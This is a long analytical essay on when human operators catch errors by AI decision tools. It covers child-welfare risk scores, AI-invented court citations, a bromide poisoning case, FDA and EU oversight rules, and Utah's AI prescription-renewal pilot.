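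Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from AI Consult. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the program's first response to some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. AI Consult responds only after clinicians have made a decision, so they keep practising and are corrected when they make mistakes, whereas colonoscopy software does part of the searching for the doctor. This difference may explain the opposite results, but Penda did not remove the program to see whether the improvement lasted, and clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the program rated well.

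### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving the staff of its child-welfare hotline a risk score. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records about the people connected with the report, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and behavioural health, to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely each is to be reported again. The worker sees one number from 1 to 20, which is the highest score for any child in the family. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

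The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of real data. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. This amounted to an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

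Call workers did well when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the recalculated score was higher and about 30% otherwise. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case after more than half of the investigations in which the displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This is partly independent evidence that the call workers had recognised real danger.

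The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They closed 34% of all calls labelled mandatory, and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of these errors were probably small and hard to notice, since a score of 17 displayed as 18 was enough to produce the label.

The workers had also heard the caller's account, which the score did not use, and they could open the county's records, which contained hundreds of items about the family. If the tool had counted a father's previous child-welfare cases as zero, the worker could still find them there. The score had been introduced because workers could not use so many items systematically on every call, but they could look up the relevant ones when the caller's account and the score did not match.

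De-Arteaga and colleagues do not claim that the workers realised the tool was broken. A worker who heard something alarming would have ordered an investigation whatever the score was. This protects the child as well as noticing the fault would, but it doesn't get the fault repaired. The researchers think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, but might also have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the original records.

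The evidence is mixed on whether the workers ignored the score. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, but among calls whose recalculated score made investigation mandatory, it rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. However, workers investigated these calls at about the same rate even when the displayed score was far too low. If the displayed score had caused the increase, the rate should have been lower for those calls. Workers may have learned from the tool which kinds of family history to look for, or there may have been too few badly mis-scored calls to reveal a difference.

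The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate from correct data. It can be wrong about a particular child, and the county did not expect workers to follow it every time. The study therefore shows that workers compensated for many faulty inputs, but not that they caught the errors the model makes when its inputs are correct.

### Court filings that cite invented cases

Language models sometimes generate fake court decisions, with names, dates and quotations, and people cite them in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It also includes a few rulings in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

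The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* counted 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. By June 2026 there were 1,600 from 35 countries, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

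People without lawyers account for about 59% of American entries. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database at Stanford, says one reason is that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer, so they turn to free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025).

These counts cannot show whether lawyers are safer operators, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. Suppose lawyers had prepared 500,000 filings with AI and self-represented people 50,000. The database would then include about 0.1% of the lawyers' filings and 1.8% of the self-represented people's, a rate some 15 times as high. If the totals were reversed, the lawyers' rate would be more than six times the other group's. The rise since 2024 is equally hard to interpret, since it may reflect more use of AI, more checking by judges and opponents, or more people reporting cases to Charlotin.

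The database also leaves out every invented case that someone removed before filing. A lawyer who checks ten citations and deletes two leaves no public record of it, so the entries include only the operators' failures. They can't be used to estimate *h*, the share of wrong outputs that operators reject.

Court records show that hundreds of trained lawyers failed to catch citations to nonexistent cases. Detecting this error takes little legal skill, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists. Judging whether a real case supports the argument takes more knowledge, and some of the records concern filings that misrepresented real decisions.

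In the 2024 Australian matter *In re Dayal*, a lawyer gave the court a list of authorities produced by an AI research tool in LEAP, his practice management software. Neither he nor anyone else at his firm had checked the list. He apologised and cooperated, and the judge referred him to the regulator for the state of Victoria. In September 2025 the regulator barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years. He knew the law and could have looked up the cases. Perhaps checking seemed unnecessary because the tool was part of professional software.

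Laypeople also have difficulty recovering from an error, because they may not know, as a lawyer would, where to look for real cases to replace fictitious ones. In a Wisconsin appeal the same year, a credit union pointed out that cases cited by its self-represented opponent, Mehlhorn, did not exist, and speculated that she had used AI. Her reply did not address this and cited eight new cases, four of which also appeared to be fictitious.

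The labels "lawyer" and "self-represented" are only rough guides to expertise. Pfefferkorn's analysis for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society began with 117 American cases involving lawyers and others working in legal practice, but two turned out to involve people representing themselves. The database lists Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, as self-represented, though he had practised law and an attorney filed his motion. Cohen found three cases with Google's chatbot Bard, which he took for a "super-charged search engine", and passed them to the attorney. Each man misunderstood who was supposed to check the cases. Another of Cohen's lawyers found that they were fake and told the court. Cohen had legal training but did not understand the program's limitations, so he met only half of McCarthy's condition.

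### A patient who replaced salt with bromide

In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a 60-year-old man who worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet and replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, but it is now used mainly for non-dietary purposes such as cleaning.

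A man who had sought diet advice from ChatGPT took bromide he had bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he came to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. Doctors had to hold him in a psychiatric ward against his will. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), his laboratory results did not suggest bromide poisoning to them until they learned what he had been taking.

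The doctors who reported the case could not verify his exchange with ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the system dangerously recommended bromide as food, or gave a possibly correct answer about replacing chloride in some other use, which he then misapplied. Either way, a doctor or pharmacist would probably have questioned the use of bromide. The man didn't know there was anything to check, and for three months no professional was involved who might have told him.

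A single case can show that such harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. Doctors publish cases because they are unusual, so someone who gets sensible advice about salt from a chatbot does not appear in a journal. The report is more useful for showing how an error gets past a lay operator.

OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Publishers of health software used much the same warning to protect themselves in the 1980s. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* also quotes the terms for OpenAI's product for healthcare organisations, which instead require users to exercise "independent professional judgment". That requirement makes sense for a doctor, but the man with the bromide lacked the professional judgement to meet it.

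### What the operators who caught errors had

The Allegheny call workers compensated best for a faulty system. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the workers' access to other information, time to examine it, freedom to disagree, and experience making the same decisions without a score. The researchers could not vary these conditions one at a time, so they can't tell which mattered most, but the other records provide some evidence.

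Information helps the operator only if it arrives by a route that the system's error has not affected. The call workers could open records that the zeros in the score had not altered. The man taking bromide had only ChatGPT's answer and his own reading of it. Penda's program had the same weakness in reverse because it relied entirely on the clinician's notes. In three of the 12 safety reports from the 2025 study, the program could not have helped because the notes lacked the necessary details or the patient had left before care was complete.

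The lawyer in *In re Dayal* could have looked at independent information but didn't. The call workers had to listen to the caller before deciding anything, so they could hardly avoid it. Designers who want an operator to check a system should probably make looking at independent evidence part of the job, rather than leave it for when the operator becomes suspicious.

It matters when the checks run and how much time they add. Penda first considered running its checks when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it. Some also wrote their notes afterwards, so an alert about a drug might appear when the patient already had it. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult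 and 13.0 without it, and most of the extra time came from visits with many responses from the program. A busier clinic might not have been able to spare the extra three minutes. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Call workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a call labelled mandatory, yet they closed a third of these calls. Requiring approval evidently does not remove an operator's authority if supervisors are willing to agree. Penda's clinicians could dismiss any alert, but managers tracked how many alerts each clinician left unresolved and told clinicians how they compared with colleagues. This helped because most alerts were right, but it also gives clinicians a reason to follow the wrong ones, about 4% in the later trial's review, to protect their ranking. The 2025 study's 12 safety reports contained no finding that following AI Consult had created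 a new danger, but that is too few reports to rule it out.

Practice may be the hardest of these conditions to preserve. The call workers had learned to interpret family records before the score existed, but anyone hired after August 2016 learned the job with the score already on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether these newcomers would correct a faulty score as well as the experienced workers did, and suggest that the answer could determine what training they need. Unaided detection fell at the Polish centres, which is a reason to ask whether the experienced workers would also keep their ability to correct the score.

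## Laws that decide who may operate a system

Allegheny County left the final decision to its call workers. Legislators now make similar choices for whole professions. An American rule on medical software is similar to McCarthy's remark about MYCIN. It exempts some advice programs from regulation if they are meant for health professionals who can check the basis of the advice. The same program is a regulated medical device if it is meant for patients.

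### One antibiotic program, two kinds of user

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It takes decision software out of the definition of a device if the software meets four criteria:

1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
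2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is meant to support a health care professional or give him recommendations.
4. It is meant to let that professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It revised the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance with a small correction on 29 January.

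One example in the guidance is a program, much like MYCIN, that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A company could sell this program to doctors, then put the same questions and rules into a phone app for patients.

| Criterion | Version for doctors | Version for patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met, because the doctor types in the facts | Met, because the patient types in the facts |
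| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met if it lists options; not met if it names one antibiotic, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate | Not met |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Met if the program explains its basis and the decision is not urgent | Not met, because no professional is involved |
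| Result | Exempt, or a device that the FDA leaves alone | A medical device |

American law allows lay people to operate the patient version, but the company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. Having the agency examine a program first is a sensible way to apply McCarthy's argument, since somebody has to know the program's limits and a patient usually doesn't.

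MYCIN would probably not qualify for the exemption, even with a doctor operating it. Its users faced critical, time-sensitive decisions, and the FDA considers a professional in that position unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. For the same reason, under its guidance, the FDA would not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but would regulate an otherwise identical one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

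### How well the American wording fits the evidence

A "health care professional" in the guidance is anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. This includes physicians, dentists, licensed practical nurses, physical therapists and speech-language pathologists. A licence is easy to verify, but its holder may know little about antibiotics. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, licensed physicians who were not radiologists usually made the wrong diagnosis after receiving incorrect advice. The guidance partly allows for this by recommending that developers name the intended professional user, and its examples assume that the user has enough training to understand the evidence behind the advice.

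The fourth criterion depends on explanation. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the program, which patients the data came from, and where its performance is poor or unknown. The output should also show when expected facts about the patient are missing. This information is more useful than the heat maps that barely helped Jabbour's clinicians, because it describes the program's limits and not just what influenced one estimate. But a developer satisfies the criterion by making review possible, and a busy professional may never open the explanation.

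The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for its strictness about urgent decisions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, complains that the agency still supports this concern with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The complaint is fair, but better evidence would not help software companies much, because clinicians and radiologists followed wrong advice even in experiments where no patient was waiting. The bias is therefore also a problem in the unhurried decisions that the exemption covers.

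A list of options meets the third criterion outright, whereas a single recommendation depends on the FDA choosing not to enforce its requirements. According to Cooley, the 2022 guidance was stricter and left software unregulated only if it offered more than one recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that were not in the statute. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis far more often when it came at the top of a list of five than when it came alone. The preference for lists still seems reasonable, since choosing from a list requires some thought, and one experiment with one model is not enough to reverse the rule. But the result suggests that the 2026 change did little harm.

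The first criterion keeps programs that read mammograms, X-rays or heart tracings under regulation even when specialists operate them. The FDA notes that it has regulated such products as devices for many years. The mammogram experiment lends some support to this rule, since even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

All four criteria concern the software's intended use. A company that says its general chatbot is not for diagnosis can argue that the chatbot is not a medical device, although many people use it for diagnosis. The distinction between doctors and patients is therefore much clearer for specialised programs than for the language models that most patients consult.

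### Oversight duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act also relies on a competent operator, but it imposes duties, whereas the American rule grants an exemption. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit, public benefits and medical devices.

Article 14 mainly requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

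The Act's phrase "capacities and limitations" is very close to McCarthy's. The Act describes the knowledge an operator needs better than the American rule does, because Article 14 requires knowledge of the particular program, which a medical licence does not show. Its requirement that the overseer have authority also matches one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. But the Act does not specify what the overseer must be competent in, so a hospital could assign someone who understands the software well and the disease poorly, and argue that he was competent.

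Knowing about automation bias also protects only weakly against it. The physicians in Qazi's 2026 trial had all trained in AI, yet they did better when a traffic light marked the recommendations to distrust. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a watch list. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Berger and colleagues tested a similar second opinion, but theirs came from someone who had not seen the AI's answer, a condition the Act does not impose.

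The oversight duties in Article 26 fall on "deployers", a term that excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A patient who asks a program about his own headache therefore does not have to be competent, and nobody has to supervise him. His protection comes from the supplier's duties, if the program counts as high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Researchers will therefore have to wait for records of how organisations carry out the duties.

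### Illinois and Utah take opposite approaches

American states license professionals, so they can decide which tasks only a licensed person may do. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Illinois passed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. These professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The fine for a violation can reach $10,000.

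In Utah, by contrast, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited period so that a company can test an AI service. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic for 12 months to use AI to renew prescriptions. The state's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making".

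The patient operates the system. He proves his identity and photographs the label of his medicine, and the program checks the prescription against a national database. He then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The program renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if his answers fit its guidelines, and otherwise refers him to a doctor. It may only handle medicines on a list of about 190, and it cannot renew controlled substances or start or change a treatment.

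Doctors withdraw from the process in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

This design allows for the lay operator's weaknesses. The photograph and the database spare the patient from having to remember a dose, and the list defines the program's domain as explicitly as MYCIN's. Its weakness is that the program cannot look up everything relevant. The office's own *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a full medical record may include a new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a recent decision to stop a drug, which the patient may not mention. The dispensing database may not show these either.

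### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it asked the state to suspend the service immediately. The board wrote that each refill requires a professional to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for new side effects or interactions. Without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

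The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal. This is a good answer for phase one, but the later phases remove that review.

The office made a better case in its May memorandum, which compared the program with what patients get now. That is often much less than the board described. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Delaying a refill can do harm too, since researchers have associated failure to take prescribed medicine with around 125,000 American deaths a year.

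The memorandum concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist can see the patient and may remember him, and an up-to-date record matters most in long-term illness. The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring it, because a requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

The office also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the program would ask about unusual bruising, other signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Most patients can answer these questions but cannot report how well their kidneys are working, so the office also wanted current laboratory results on file. That proposal seems inconsistent with the memorandum's statement that the list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

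TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. At these rates, doctors would disagree with about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests. According to slides from the State of Utah, the disagreements generally carried mild risk, and reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Some of the 65 may therefore be differences of opinion rather than errors.

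Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample is small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. A high agreement rate could also mean either that the AI is good or that the reviewers are careless, because a doctor who approved every renewal without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could tell these apart by having doctors decide the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

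The phases are also too short to rule out rare harm. If doctors reviewed one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and found no dangerous error, they could be 95% confident only that the rate of such errors was below about 1.2%. If they still found none after all 1,250 patients, the limit would be 0.24%. If the early rate of disagreement continued in phase three, a 5–10% sample would catch between three and seven of the 65 disputed renewals. Sampling can reveal that the program is getting worse, but it would miss most of the patients with a wrong renewal.

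In October 2026 the pilot was still in phase one, and Utah was expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies with pilots. One of them, Nolla Health, may issue first prescriptions for some acne treatments based on photographs adults take of their own faces. At first, doctors check these prescriptions before they are issued, but later some of the checks may take place afterwards.

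Federal law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, and the FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

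Neither state's approach follows directly from the experiments. Illinois forbids an AI to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if it would do them well. Its law applies to people who offer therapy, so it may not cover someone who confides in a general chatbot. Utah is at least collecting evidence, though a routine prescription refill is a much easier task than therapy. A state could reasonably adopt both rules.

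### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that such rules protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two objections. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, as research on automation bias suggests. Second, the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can buy a questionable program, put an employee in front of it and tell critics that a human makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor can also blame the employee when something goes wrong.

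Utah's reply to its medical board shows how human review can legitimise a system, since the doctor's review was the state's main reason for continuing. But the state had also limited the drugs, required monthly reports and kept the power to cancel. Green's criticism applies most strongly to a policy whose only safeguard is human review.

He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This would improve on both the American and European wording, which specifies the operator's qualifications or the system's design but not how many wrong outputs the operator must catch. An agency could measure how many the operator catches by planting errors, as researchers do. But few organisations would pass such a test, and some would respond by running the program without a human.

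The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest an accident can take the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Attention fell on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

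A law that requires an expert operator can make the expert answerable for errors he had no realistic chance of finding, as when a radiologist has to approve hundreds of AI readings a day.

Utah's agreement avoids this for doctors who have no direct contact with the patient. The state will not discipline them merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI issues. Responsibility then has to rest with the company, and the agreement preserves every legal remedy that a harmed patient has against it. Yet in its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient harmed by a renewal could have faced a company that denied liability and a doctor whom the state would not discipline. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked Doctronic to remove the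 malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. The state later listed clearer terms on liability among the improvements to the pilot.

### The case for a responsible professional

Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical board, asked who is liable if a refill does harm. Accountability is a reason to require a professional, however accurate the system is. A doctor can explain a decision to the patient, reconsider it, and lose his licence if he was negligent, and he usually carries insurance that can compensate the patient. In *In re Dayal*, the regulator could discipline the Australian lawyer but had no comparable power over his research tool.

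This argument holds even though experts often fail to improve on a good system. A person who has lost a benefit or suffered a bad reaction needs someone with the authority to hear the complaint and fix the problem. A professional who must answer for the results also has a reason to stop using a program that keeps failing, whereas a patient with only one case would never discover the repeated failures.

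However, accountability can lead to more errors if it requires the professional to approve every output. In the illustrative example, the doctor's checks on the 98% accurate system added 41 wrong answers per 1,000 cases. Few patients would accept that many extra errors so that they could hold a doctor legally liable.

The law can often make a doctor or a company answerable for choosing a system, setting its limits and monitoring its results without requiring anyone to review each case. It can also give patients a right to human review on request, which Doctronic's patients have at every stage. This right helps people who know that something has gone wrong, such as a patient whose prescription renewal the program refuses. It helps much less when someone receives the wrong drug and has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the patients least able to judge the advice still depend on somebody else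 to check it.

Elish's objection limits whom the law can fairly hold responsible. A doctor should be responsible for a renewal if he had the record, the time and the power to refuse it. If his name was merely on a form, the company that built the program and decided how many cases he would see should be responsible instead.
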